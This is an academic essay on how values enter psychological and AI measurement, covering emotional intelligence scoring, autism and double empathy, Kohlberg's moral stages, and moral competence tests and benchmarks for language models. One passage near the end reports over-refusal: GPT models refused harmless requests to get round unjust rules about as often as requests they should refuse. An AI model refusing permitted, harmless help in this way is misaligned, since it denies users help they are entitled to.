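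In reply, Mayer and colleagues distinguish convergent thinking, or finding the correct answer, from conventional thinking, or having a limited point of view. Everyone who takes a reading test is expected to find the same point in a passage, and people don't consider the high scorers conformists. Artists also need to know how people ordinarily react, since a composer rarely achieves originality by playing off key. Ordinary intelligence tests depend on agreement too. For parts of the Wechsler adult test, two members of the development team sorted each answer into a category and resolved their disagreements. The team then decided whether each category earned 0, 1 or 2 points.

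This reply deals well with the artist, but it does not help the person who sees through the smile. She knows how most people would read the face and knows that they are mistaken. Mayer and colleagues supply a similar case themselves. If asked why Billy beat up Bobby, most people would probably say that Billy was unhappy about himself. Some research suggests that bullies tend to have high self-esteem, but someone who answered on that basis would lose marks.

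Consensus can settle what "envy" means, as it settles what counts as correct English, but it is only evidence of whether the woman in the photograph was happy. Like Weber's statistician, a psychologist can count how often people depart from the usual meaning of "envy" without making any moral or political judgement. If the answer key gives the wrong emotion for the photograph, the error is factual rather than moral or political, as it would be if the key to a birdsong test named the wrong bird.

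Non-epistemic values enter more easily when the questions concern managing emotions. Mayer and colleagues describe this skill as managing emotions in a way that enhances personal growth and social relations. Suppose a woman stays angry about an injustice at work, although she is losing friends because of her anger. If most of the norm sample would advise her to calm down, she loses marks for disagreeing with them about what is worth losing friends over. The revised test avoids much of this problem because its questions specify the emotional outcome, and test-takers judge which response would achieve it. Their answers are conditional advice of the sort that Elqayam and Evans accept.

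In *The validity of the MSCEIT* (2012), the test's developers defended its original scoring, but they have since replaced it. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025) mentions the criticism that a general consensus might fail to identify people who are especially good at understanding emotions. For the revised test, eight psychologists scored every possible answer with the help of manuals that summarised the research on emotions. They then discussed their disagreements, and the researchers dropped questions that had no clear answer. A perceptive test-taker can now earn full marks for an unpopular answer if the panel agrees with it. But dropping questions on which experts disagree may remove the ones that would reveal unusual insight.

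The new test still measures high scorers less precisely. For someone who scores 130, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 15 points either way, compared with about 9 points for someone who scores 85. Scores on the old and new tests correlate at 0.69 after statistical corrections. This correlation does not isolate the effect of the new key, because the new test also has different questions.

A simpler way to set the scoring key for the photograph is to ask the woman how she felt. The authors tried this "target scoring" on their early tests but gave it up because it suits only some questions and because some people respond idiosyncratically. The second reason makes sense if the aim is to measure how well someone reads typical people, but for measuring how well someone understands an unusual person, that person's own account is the obvious standard, even though she may sometimes misjudge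 her own feelings.

### Autism and the double empathy problem

Psychiatrists diagnose autism partly by lifelong difficulties with social communication and interaction. For a long time, the leading explanation has been a weak "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. The false-belief test with the marble is one way to measure this ability. *Theory of autistic mind* notes that researchers have commonly used the same idea to explain why autistic people may miss what a speaker implies. *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (Crompton, Ropar and colleagues, 2020) cites studies in which autistic people did worse than others at recognising emotions in faces and voices, detecting sarcasm and noticing social blunders. The theory-of-mind explanation attributes misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people to a deficit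 in the autistic person.

Damian Milton, an autistic scholar, thinks this puts the problem in the wrong place. In *On the ontological status of autism* (2012), he defines the "double empathy problem" as a "disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors", meaning that two people with very different outlooks each fail to understand the other. He argues that the people in a social situation create its meaning together, so there is no fixed meaning that one person reads correctly and the other misses. Non-autistic people also guess at what is in autistic people's minds, and he says these guesses are often wildly inaccurate. Non-autistic people notice the breakdown more because it is unusual for them, whereas autistic people experience it every day. He suggests that many autistic people, because they have to live in non-autistic society, understand it better than its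 members understand them.

Milton offered an argument rather than new data, but other researchers have found evidence that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which non-autistic people had trouble identifying autistic people's facial expressions and mental states, and overestimated how egocentric autistic people were. If the woman in the photograph were autistic, a mostly non-autistic norm sample might misread her, and a consensus key would then reward test-takers for making the same mistake.

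These findings do not show that the two groups misunderstand each other equally, and they do not refute the studies of sarcasm and faces. Milton can largely accept those studies. He agrees that autistic people often lack insight into how non-autistic people see things. In *The double empathy problem*, Milton (2018) also grants that they can struggle to understand other people's intentions, but he objects to calling this a deficit in one party.

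### Passing a story along a chain

If the trouble comes from a mismatch, autistic people should communicate well with one another. In 2020 Crompton and colleagues tested this with a version of the children's game of telephone. A researcher read a surreal story with 30 details to the first of eight people, who retold it to the second, and so on down the chain. Each person's score was the number of details they passed on. The 72 participants formed three autistic chains, three non-autistic chains and three in which autistic and non-autistic people alternated. All participants knew which kind of chain they were in.

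The average score was 12.4 in the non-autistic chains, 13.0 in the autistic ones and 8.9 in the mixed ones. Participants also rated how easy, enjoyable, successful, friendly and awkward they found each exchange. These ratings of rapport were generally lower in the mixed chains, although people retelling the story in the all-autistic chains gave similarly low ratings.

The scores fit Milton's account, but the evidence is weaker than one might expect from 72 participants. There were only three chains of each kind, and one forgetful person near the start can lower a whole chain's scores, because nobody can pass on a detail that the previous person left out. The mixed chains already had lower scores at the first person, who had heard the story from the researcher. Those first participants may have told an autistic listener less than they remembered, or they may just have had worse memories.

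To allow for the poor start, the researchers recalculated each score as a percentage of the first person's score. The mixed chains still did worse, averaging 52 per cent compared with 59 per cent for the non-autistic chains and 64 per cent for the autistic ones. The researchers also concluded that the mixed chains lost details faster, but their regression on the original scores suggests the opposite. In that regression, the mixed chains are about 5.5 details behind the non-autistic ones at the first person, then lose about 1.6 details per person, while the non-autistic chains lose about 2.2.

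The 2025 experiment was a much stronger test. A journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected any data, and 311 people took part in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, 154 of them autistic. They formed 54 chains, most with six members. Each chain passed on a surreal story and a passage of obscure science, again with 30 details in each. Crompton and colleagues expected chains that mixed autistic and non-autistic people to do worse. That had been the most striking result in 2020, but it did not replicate, and they found no significant difference between the three kinds of chain. Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predict the data, favoured a model that ignored the kind of chain by about 8 to 1 for the story and 125 to 1 for the science passage.

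The autistic chains' good performance mostly replicated. They lost details a little faster than the non-autistic chains, but nobody had predicted this difference and it only just reached statistical significance. The results for rapport are less favourable to Milton. On a scale from 0 to 500, people who retold a passage in a non-autistic chain rated rapport about 36 points higher than those in mixed chains and about 33 points higher than those in autistic chains. Matching autistic people with one another therefore brought little or no advantage over a mixed chain. Telling participants about one another's diagnoses seemed to help, as listeners who knew gave ratings about 20 points higher.

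In *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment within and between autistic and non-autistic* (Wilks, Foster and colleagues, 2025), participants showed one another how to twist a puzzle into the shape of a dog. The kind of chain again made no difference to how well they did. The participants seem to have been almost exactly the same people as before, so this is not really a second replication.

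Crompton and colleagues suggest that differences in age, gender and ethnicity within the larger sample may have hidden the effect of autism. They also point out that retelling a passage is more one-sided than a real conversation. Either explanation could be right, but the experiment tested neither.

Both experiments count against the idea that autistic people are poor communicators whatever the task. They are weaker evidence about theory of mind, because retelling a story about a bear takes memory and clear speech but little insight into the listener's feelings. Someone could retell the story well and still miss sarcasm. The results also may not apply to autistic people who do not speak or who have an intellectual disability, since everyone in the 2025 study communicated by speech and the average IQ was well above 100.

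### Competent with whom

Milton's claim about where to locate the problem does not depend on how the mixed chains performed. Suppose that psychologists ask people what a partner is feeling and use the partner's own account as the key. The average scores out of 20 might look like this:

| | Autistic partner | Non-autistic partner |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic person judging | 16 | 11 |
| Non-autistic person judging | 11 | 16 |

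These figures are invented, but researchers could collect real ones. Each measures how well one kind of person understands another, and together they give no reason to rank either group above the other. Competence in this sense depends on both people, much as how easy someone is to understand depends on who is listening.

One group scores higher than the other when we average over the partners people are likely to meet. If one person in 50 is autistic and people meet at random, non-autistic people will average 15.9 and autistic people 11.1. If 49 people in 50 were autistic, the two averages would be reversed. A test that used only non-autistic faces and voices would therefore show a large gap in "social competence", even though the two groups are equally good at understanding their own members and equally bad at understanding each other.

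The averages are still facts, and a psychologist may use them to predict that an autistic person will have more trouble with strangers in a mostly non-autistic society, without saying who ought to change. Calling the autistic person deficient adds a value judgement. When two people misunderstand each other, both have failed to understand, so blaming only one of them means treating the other's manner as the norm. Autistic people often speak in a direct, literal way that some non-autistic people find rude and other autistic people welcome. Calling this speech rude both describes and evaluates it, but widespread disapproval does not make directness a fault unless statistical normality is itself the standard of a healthy mind.

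But some difficulties do not depend on the partner. A person who cannot tell anyone that she is in pain will have trouble with autistic and non-autistic people alike, so her scores would be low in both columns of the table. It is less clear how many of autistic people's problems are like this. Crompton and colleagues list loneliness, fewer friendships, trouble finding and keeping work, and poorer mental health, but prejudice and mutual misunderstanding could cause all of these. They also cite a study in which both autistic and non-autistic observers judged the autistic adults in videos less favourably than the non-autistic adults. Perhaps a shared manner is not enough to make a good impression, or perhaps the autistic observers had absorbed the majority's opinion of people like themselves.

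When a person does have the same difficulty with every partner, their own aims can supply the standard. An autistic woman might want close friends but be unable to tell when any of them is upset, including her autistic friends, and be miserable about it. She falls short of something she wants, like the patient who longed for the melon and could not eat it. An assessor can establish this without treating non-autistic manners as correct. Calling her difficulty a deficit would still be a prudential judgement, because it implies that she would be better off without it, but she shares that judgement. Milton himself accepts that defining autism as a social deficit may help direct people to support services.

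A person's own wishes are not always a reliable guide, though. Milton warns that people can come to accept others' negative view of them, and an autistic man may want to seem less autistic mainly because his colleagues have been unkind. Many autistic people hide their traits to fit in, which researchers call masking. Crompton and colleagues suggest that masking may have improved communication in the mixed chains of their 2025 study, though they did not measure it. They also suggest that masking in everyday life may damage mental health in the long term. If they are right, an autistic participant and her non-autistic partner could pass on the same number of details and look equally competent, even though she did most of the adjusting.

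## Moral competence in people and in language models

Moral competence is the ability to judge or act well morally, so people who disagree about right and wrong are likely to disagree about who has it. Nobody can check the answer to a moral question the way the writer of a face-reading test can check an answer, by asking the woman in the photograph how she felt. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg tried to avoid this difficulty by scoring the reasons people gave for a moral judgement instead of the judgement itself.

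### Heinz and the six stages

In *Indoctrination versus Relativity in Value Education* (1971), Kohlberg tells the story he used most often. A woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist in her town has discovered a drug that might save her. He charges $2,000 for a small dose, ten times what it costs him to make. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only $1,000, and the druggist refuses to lower the price or let him pay later. Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. In a national survey, 75 per cent of American adults said it was wrong to steal it, though most said they might do it.

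Kohlberg did not mark either verdict as correct. He asked people for their reasons and sorted these into six stages. At the first two, people think about consequences for themselves. At the next two, they think about what their family or society expects. At the last two, they appeal to principles that they think hold whatever any group believes. The answers below are invented, but they follow Kohlberg's descriptions:

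| Stage | A reason to steal | A reason not to steal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Punishment and obedience | He will get into trouble if he lets her die. | He will go to prison. |
| 2. Self-interest and exchange | She does a lot for him, so he needs her alive. | Prison would cost him more than losing her. |
| 3. Approval and affection | A good husband would do it. | His family would be ashamed of a thief. |
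| 4. Law and order | He took on a duty to her when they married. | Society depends on people obeying the law. |
| 5. Social contract and rights | Her right to live outweighs a property law. | People agreed on the law fairly, so he should try to change it. |
| 6. Universal principles | Every human life has a worth that property lacks. | Other patients may need the drug, and their lives are worth as much as hers. |

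Kohlberg developed the scheme from interviews with 75 American boys. About half of most people's reasoning fell at a single stage, whatever the dilemma. The boys seemed to move up one stage at a time, though a person could stop at any stage. At ten, a boy called Tommy wanted to save many unimportant people rather than one important person, because the many would own more furniture between them. Kohlberg put this at stage 1. At 13, Tommy thought a man could replace his dying wife, though it would not be quite the same (stage 2). At 16, he talked about the attachment between family members (stage 3).

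Kohlberg also used the distinction between the structure of an answer and its content to compare cultures. He asked boys in a Taiwanese village whether a man should steal food for his starving wife. Many said he should, because her funeral would cost a lot. In a village of the Atayal, an indigenous people of Taiwan, funerals mattered less, and boys said the man needed his wife to cook. Kohlberg scored both answers as stage 2, since both treat the wife's life as useful to her husband.

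### Whether a later stage is a better one

Kohlberg believed that people at later stages reason better about morality. He argued for this in another 1971 paper, "From Is to Ought", which Crysdale (1987), in *From “Is” to “Ought”*, reviews in detail. His argument runs roughly like this:

- Certain formal features make a judgement a moral one. It is impersonal, for example, and applies to everyone in the same situation.
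- Judgements have more of these features at each stage. Tommy's view at 16 protects a woman whose husband loves her, but says nothing about a woman with no husband.
- Only judgements at the last stage have the features in full.
- Later stages are therefore more adequate morally, as well as later in life.

The order in which people reach the stages could not establish this by itself, and Kohlberg denied that one can derive an "ought" from an "is". Many people become more cynical with age, but that does not make cynicism wise. The first premise, about what makes a judgement moral, comes from philosophy. Kohlberg and Power wrote in *Moral Development, Religious Thinking, and the Question of a Seventh Stage* that philosophical analysis of moral development must come before empirical inquiry, though the findings can lead researchers to revise that analysis. The statement that one person is more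 morally developed than another is therefore a mixed claim in Alexandrova's sense.

Scoring by structure excludes one obvious bias, because a marker who thinks theft is always wrong must still give Heinz's defenders and critics the same stage if their reasons have the same form. But Kohlberg did not claim to be neutral about morality as a whole. He thought scientists who adopt moral relativism also take a position, and that teaching relativism to children is a kind of indoctrination. A pupil who has learned that all values are relative can tell a teacher who catches him cheating that his own values allow it. Carol Gilligan, who became Kohlberg's best-known critic, praised his bravery "in countering the claim that psychology was a value-neutral social science", according to an EBSCO research guide.

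Formal features probably cannot support the argument. Crysdale quotes the philosopher William Alston's objection that a judgement based on "a principle of racial destiny" can be just as firm about what people ought to do as one based on justice. She adds that people at every stage apply their judgements to everyone in their social world, and that this world grows from one stage to the next. Near the end of "From Is to Ought", Kohlberg replied that nobody had proposed a satisfactory alternative to justice. This challenges his critics to find one, but it does not show that justice follows from the form of moral judgement.

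Structure can't be separated from content at the top of the scale either. The table gives a stage 6 reason on each side, but Kohlberg expected people at that stage to look for a decision that anyone involved could accept without knowing which role they would play. Someone who might turn out to be Heinz, his wife or the druggist would presumably rather risk losing the price of a dose than risk dying for lack of one. They would therefore want Heinz to steal, and a person who puts property first could hardly reach stage 6, however carefully they argued. The result might change if the roles included future patients, who need druggists to keep discovering drugs, so whoever decides which roles to include has to consider more than the form of the reasoning.

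Kohlberg later dropped stage 6 from the stages he claimed to have found, partly because he had too little evidence that people reach it, but he kept it as the ideal end point of development.

### Gilligan's objection

Gilligan, a colleague of Kohlberg's at Harvard, argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that his scale undervalues one way of thinking about morality. She compared the answers of two 11-year-olds, Jake and Amy. Jake thought Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy thought he should not, because he might go to prison and leave his wife with nobody to look after her. She wanted Heinz and the druggist to talk until they found another way. On Kohlberg's scale, Amy's answers seemed to be about a stage below Jake's. Gilligan thought Amy saw the problem as a broken relationship that called for care, while Jake saw it as a conflict between rights that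 called for justice.

The scale gives some support to this complaint. Kohlberg's definition of stage 3 includes valuing a life because of the affection of family and others, so an answer based on personal ties is likely to score below one based on rights. His original participants were all boys. In 1969 Kohlberg and Kramer reported that women tended to score at stage 3 and men at stage 4. Kohlberg later attributed the gap to flaws in early versions of the scoring system, which he revised.

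Larger reviews found much smaller differences. In 1984, Lawrence Walker reviewed studies that used Kohlberg's interview and found no significant difference between the sexes in the great majority of samples. Where men did score higher, they often had more education or higher-status jobs. In 1986, Stephen Thoma analysed results from the Defining Issues Test, a written test based on Kohlberg's stages. Women scored slightly higher on average, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores vary).

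In 2000 Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde combined studies of how much people use care reasoning and justice reasoning. Women used care reasoning somewhat more (d = 0.28) and men used justice reasoning somewhat more (d = 0.19). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average woman uses care reasoning more than about 61 per cent of men do, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that men and women have different moralities, and against the charge that Kohlberg's test generally gives women lower scores. They do not resolve Gilligan's objection to the ranking. If half of the men and half of the women reasoned as Amy did, and all of them were scored a stage lower for it, this would lower both averages equally, but the scale would still undervalue care if care deserves a higher place. Comparing men's and women's scores cannot settle whether it does,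 because that is a moral question.

Kohlberg could reply that justice already includes care. He held that concern for human welfare becomes an expression of justice when people use it to decide between competing claims. In one of his stage 6 answers, a young man called Richard appeals to "the principles of justice and love". But Amy suggested that people keep talking, which does not decide between the claims. Crysdale complains that Kohlberg also dismissed whole traditions, such as the Christian moral philosophy that starts from love.

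### Who reaches the higher stages

Kohlberg found the same order of stages among boys in the United States, Mexico and Taiwan, and no important differences between religions. By age 16, however, stage 5 reasoning was much more common in the United States than in the other two. In two isolated villages, one in Turkey and one in Yucatán, reasoning from social expectations had still not clearly overtaken reasoning from self-interest at that age. Middle-class children also moved faster and further through the stages than working-class children. In 1985, John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 cultural areas. The studies largely supported the order of the lower stages, but he found no stage 5 reasoning in traditional village societies.

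Kohlberg attributed such gaps to differences in how fast people develop. This is possible, since villagers may have fewer reasons to think about laws that bind strangers. A reading test is not unfair just because few people in a village without a school can pass it, but people agree more about what reading is than about what good moral reasoning is. Kohlberg called stage 5 the "official" morality of the American government and Constitution, so it is unsurprising that Americans reached it more often. Snarey suspected that the scoring manual failed to recognise principled reasoning about community. A village elder who wants two families to live in peace might have a carefully considered principle, but a marker looking for individual rights could put it at stage 3 or 4. The figures on who reaches stage 5 do not show which explanation is right. To find out, researchers would have to decide what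 principled reasoning about community looks like and then re-examine the interviews.

### From appropriate answers to competence

Researchers have also given Kohlbergian tests to large language models. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, the 2023 model GPT-4 scored about as well as graduate students on the Defining Issues Test. Test-takers choose from a list of considerations instead of explaining their own. A person who does this well has probably thought about morality, but a model may have learned from its training text which considerations sound mature.

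Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a roadmap for better tests in *Nature* in 2026. The roadmap starts from Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, as Freire, Nahon and colleagues explain in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, describes the roadmap with help from the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author. A model performs well morally if it gives appropriate answers, and it is competent if it gives them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

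It is hard to infer a model's competence from its performance, because the model may be imitating without understanding. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem in their roadmap. Models' training data includes the standard dilemmas and much of what people have written about them, so Haas and colleagues want new questions that a model will get wrong if it merely guesses the expected answer. They also want researchers to reword each question, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question in open-ended and multiple-choice form.

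Moral questions also involve many considerations at once. It is usually wrong to lie to your spouse, but not if you are planning a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues suggest changing such details one at a time, because a competent model should change its judgement only when the detail is morally relevant. This is a good way to detect imitation, but the tester has to know beforehand which details matter morally.

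The roadmap's remaining problem is moral pluralism. Norms vary between cultures and areas of life, and Haas and colleagues do not think a cleverer test can solve this. May does not believe current systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might.

### When nobody points out what matters

Most test questions already single out the relevant considerations. In the Heinz story, nearly every sentence bears on whether he should steal. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found only one that required a model to pick out the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information.

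Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested how much difference this makes. They asked for five things in response to each scenario:

- the morally relevant features
- how important each feature is
- why it matters
- what the person in the scenario should do
- what further information would help

Six language models and members of the public responded to moral scenarios. The first experiment used 12 scenarios from published datasets, including the Heinz dilemma. For the second, the researchers created 12 new scenarios that avoided morally loaded words and included irrelevant details. In one, a volunteer visits a family who want to adopt a cat. The children are thin and have holes in their clothes, it has recently rained, and a train passes outside. The volunteer's boss tells him not to mention what he saw. Professional philosophers also responded to the new scenarios.

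Nearly 600 people in each experiment then compared answers in pairs and said which was better on each of the five tasks. From these choices, Kilov and colleagues estimated a score β for each system, with the public's answers set at zero. A system with score β should win a comparison with the public's answer with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−β). For identifying the relevant features, their scores imply these chances:

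| System | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Philosophers | Not tested | No significant difference |

No model did significantly worse than the public at any of the five tasks on the published scenarios. On the new scenarios, Claude and Gemini also did worse than the public at weighing the features. No model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

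The reversal is real but modest, and the irrelevant details may not explain all of it. The two experiments used different scenarios and different judges, and the models may have seen the published scenarios in training. The researchers also picked the best human answer to each scenario for comparison with the models. The philosophers' failure to beat the public could mean that philosophical training adds little here, or that the judges could not recognise better reasoning. Like the consensus key for the photograph, the judges' preferences are evidence of quality but do not determine it.

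Newer models seem to have overcome the problem with irrelevant details. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), describes a later test with 1,000 scenarios. His group asked models to identify the relevant features of each scenario, then asked again after adding irrelevant details, a chat transcript or other distractions. The newer models identified largely the same features both times, but the distractions badly confused a very small model. Lazar concludes that picking out what matters in short written scenarios seems "basically solved", though he allows that the test may be too easy.

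Comparing a model's two answers doesn't require anyone to supply the correct list of features, but a model could overlook the same important feature both times and still do well. To find such omissions, somebody has to say which features are important, and people may disagree. In another of Kilov and colleagues' scenarios, Julian's grandmother serves him octopus at her 80th birthday dinner, a week after he finished a book about how intelligent octopuses are. Someone who thinks animals have moral claims on us will count the book as relevant, while someone who thinks they have none may consider it relevant only for its effect on Julian's conscience.

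### Whether a pluralist standard is neutral

Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 52 compared models' verdicts with a reference answer, often one from crowd workers. Snoswell and colleagues think this is a mistake because, outside extreme cases, reasonable people can disagree about most complex moral problems. Taking a majority vote does not solve the problem, since the majority can contradict itself. Suppose three people consider whether Heinz may steal:

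| | Has Heinz tried every honest way? | May people steal to save a life if, and only if, every honest way has failed? | May Heinz steal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No, they may never steal | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's judgements are consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a different majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A model that matched the majority on every question would get full marks even though its answers were inconsistent.

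Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask whether a model is reasonable. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, and it should support them with adequate reasons and treat similar cases alike. Its mistakes should also be reasonable ones. Snoswell and colleagues take the idea of reasonable disagreement from the political philosopher John Rawls, who wanted people with different moral views to be able to live together on fair terms.

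There is a good case for calling this standard neutral. A model can pass whether it tells Heinz to steal or not, so the tester can check its consistency without deciding which verdict is right. Consistency is useful to people of almost any moral outlook. Snoswell and colleagues also want models to be steerable, so that a user or community can direct a model towards its own moral framework, within limits.

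But those limits introduce a moral position. The believer in racial destiny from Alston's objection could be consistent and have a reason for every verdict. To fail him, a tester has to say that his verdicts fall outside the acceptable range or that his reasons are bad. Lazar describes the range as what is "socially acceptable". If this means whatever a society actually accepts, a tester could measure it with a survey, without making any moral judgement, but a model that defended slavery could have passed in a society that kept slaves. If it means what a society *should* accept, the tester needs a moral view to apply it. Snoswell and colleagues also defend their standard by appealing to social cooperation and to the respect people show when they justify themselves to one another. Someone who thinks that there is one true morality, and that nobody is owed toleration for moral error, would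 reject that defence.

The case for calling the standard a moral position is stronger. The standard is neutral between many moral views, but it excludes others on moral grounds, so it is not value-free. It can still be fairer than a scoring key that accepts only one verdict on Heinz, and most people would agree with many of its exclusions.

They would agree less about when to obey a rule. Lazar's group collected requests for help getting round rules that the researchers considered unjust, illegitimate or absurd, when helping would hurt nobody. They also included requests that a model would be right to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate. Lazar counts this as a failure of moral competence. Someone reasoning at Kohlberg's stage 4 might think some of the refusals were correct, because people should obey a bad rule until somebody changes it.

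Haas and colleagues suggest that the world may need a separate test of moral competence for each culture. This would stop testers in one country from marking everyone by their own norms, but they would still have to choose between norms within each culture. In one of the published scenarios that Kilov and colleagues used, Rajesh is a schoolteacher in a small town in northern India. His neighbours are strict vegetarians for religious reasons and will not rent to anyone who cooks meat. One landlord offers him a house if he eats meat only indoors and never tells anybody. Anyone writing a test for that town would have to decide whether Rajesh may accept, and the landlord and the neighbours would probably disagree about that.

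## What a description of AI benchmarks reveals about their values

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. Most benchmarks test abilities less disputed than moral judgement, such as fixing software or answering chemistry questions, and the companies that publish the scores seldom mention values. But somebody had to choose the tasks, the right answers and how much each task counts. Writing down those choices makes it easier to see which ones depend on a view about what is good, worthwhile or correct.

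### How to describe a benchmark

Anyone describing a benchmark can start with these questions:

- Which tasks does it contain, and which did the designers leave out?
- Who wrote the right answers, and how did they settle disagreements?
- How much does each task count towards the total?
- Do the tasks suit the stated purpose?
- If we change one of these choices, does the ranking of the systems change?

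Tracing the source of a benchmark's answers can expose plain mistakes. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, cite research that found wrong labels on an average of 3.3 per cent of items in some of the most popular datasets, including ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million pictures. ImageNet also took its categories from a hierarchy of words that dates from the 1980s and includes "harlot" and "slattern". A zoologist can correct the label if a wolf is marked as a dog, but nobody can check whether a woman in a photograph is a slattern without a view about how women ought to behave. A model that earns a point for matching that label is therefore rewarded for agreeing with somebody's disapproval of her.

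Comparing a benchmark's tasks with its purpose can explain some odd scores. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of graduate-level questions from nearly 1,000 experts. According to the University of Sydney (2026), the organisers tried every question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model could answer. When they released the exam in early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 2.7 per cent right. That score doesn't measure how much graduate-level knowledge the model lacked, because the organisers had removed the questions it was likely to answer correctly. Their method makes sense for a test meant to leave room for later models to improve, but it would be a poor way to find out whether a model could help a chemistry student.

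Changing the weights can reverse a ranking, as it did with Maya's and Tom's verbal and spatial scores. Take an invented benchmark that tests how well a system writes code and how well it explains code to a beginner:

| System | Writing code | Explaining code | Average with equal weights | Average if writing counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 80 |
| B | 70 | 75 | 72.5 | 71.25 |

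B is ahead with equal weights and A is ahead with the others. If writing code gets a share w of the weight, A scores 50 + 40w and B scores 75 − 5w. The scores are equal when w is 5/9, so A leads when writing code carries more than about 56 per cent of the weight. A software company might choose a larger share than that, and a school might choose a smaller one. But if B had scored higher than A on both abilities, no set of weights could have put A ahead. So before arguing about the weights in a published ranking, it helps to check whether the ranking depends on them.

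The penalty for a wrong answer is also a weight. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* explains that AA-Omniscience, a test of technical knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis, adds points for correct answers, subtracts them for false ones and gives none for refusals to answer. If one model gets 60 questions out of 100 right and 40 wrong, it knows more answers than a model that gets 50 right and 10 wrong and declines the rest. But the second model wins by 40 points to 20 if a false answer loses as many points as a correct one gains. The right size for the penalty depends on how much harm a false answer does, and it can do far more in a pharmacy than in a pub quiz.

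Test conditions can also change a score greatly. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar environments without instructions, so it has to work out the goal by exploring. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the organisers' standard software, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Anyone judging the model's competence has to decide whether losing its earlier reasoning is an obstacle to set aside, like a patient's fear, or a limitation of the model. The organisers published both figures, so readers can decide this for themselves.

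### SuperGLUE, HELM and the choice of tasks

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li extend their arguments about intelligence tests to AI benchmarks. They regard machine intelligence as a thick concept too, because a benchmark score both describes how a system performed and ranks it as better or worse than its rivals. They use "ethical values" broadly, to include any view about which actions or outcomes are worth pursuing. They argue that such values affect which tasks are chosen for a benchmark, which evidence is used to support its validity, and what research it encourages.

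Their main example of task choice compares two older benchmarks for language models. SuperGLUE, from 2019, averages scores on eight English-language tasks. Its designers wanted to measure progress towards "general-purpose language understanding". Critics led by Deborah Raji replied that the tasks were selected unsystematically, based more on convenience than on any account of what understanding a language involves, and that this selection could not support a claim about general ability.

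Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), from 2022, adds a task that SuperGLUE lacks, recognising toxic language. The paper states openly that its chosen uses of language models are ones that matter to society. HELM scores each use by several measures, so that accuracy is not the only thing that counts. The paper also lists what is missing and describes plans to revise the benchmark as the technology and people's concerns change. It accepts that a single total can sometimes simplify a decision, but separate measures make it easier to see what a model gains in one respect and loses in another.

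HELM's designers were more candid, but their benchmark depends on values just as much or, if anything, more, because "toxic" is a thick word and people in different countries may disagree about which remarks deserve it. SuperGLUE's average, by contrast, is a fact about eight tasks, whatever the reasons for selecting them. Weber would have treated that selection as a choice of topic. But SuperGLUE's designers also presented the eight tasks as a measure of progress in understanding language generally. Someone who thinks that recognising an insult is part of understanding a language could reject that description without disputing any of the scores. The objection would be about what understanding a language involves, so it need not be a moral one.

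Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Developers often test a model on examples held back from the dataset they used to train it. A model that succeeds has learned the patterns in that dataset, but it may still fail elsewhere. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that because designers cannot check a model's performance everywhere, they have to decide which languages, cultures and kinds of work matter most. Many benchmarks, for example, favour American English.

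This is a good argument about what designers choose to predict, but it proves less about validity itself. Suppose designers say their benchmark predicts how well a model will answer customers in Nigeria. Their values helped them choose that claim, but anyone who cares only about truth must still test it by comparing the scores with how well the model answers those customers.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also describe what they call path dependence, in which a benchmark helps to shape the systems later tested with it. Designs that score well attract money and researchers. Engineers then write better software for them, and other approaches fall further behind. Nearly all the tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, involved matching sequences of text, which suited the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Nobody knows how well Bayesian models would do if they had received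 as much investment. Benchmarks for recognising objects in pictures may have had a similar effect. Machines rely more on texture and less on shape than people do, and most of these benchmarks do not penalise them for it.

The transformer may have succeeded because it was the better design, so it is hard to tell how much benchmarks contributed. Even if publishing a score influences which designs succeed, that does not put a value judgement into the score. But path dependence limits what a comparison can show. A benchmark may show which design is better now, after years of unequal investment, but not which would be better if both had received the same attention. Someone deciding how to spend public research money may care more about the second question.

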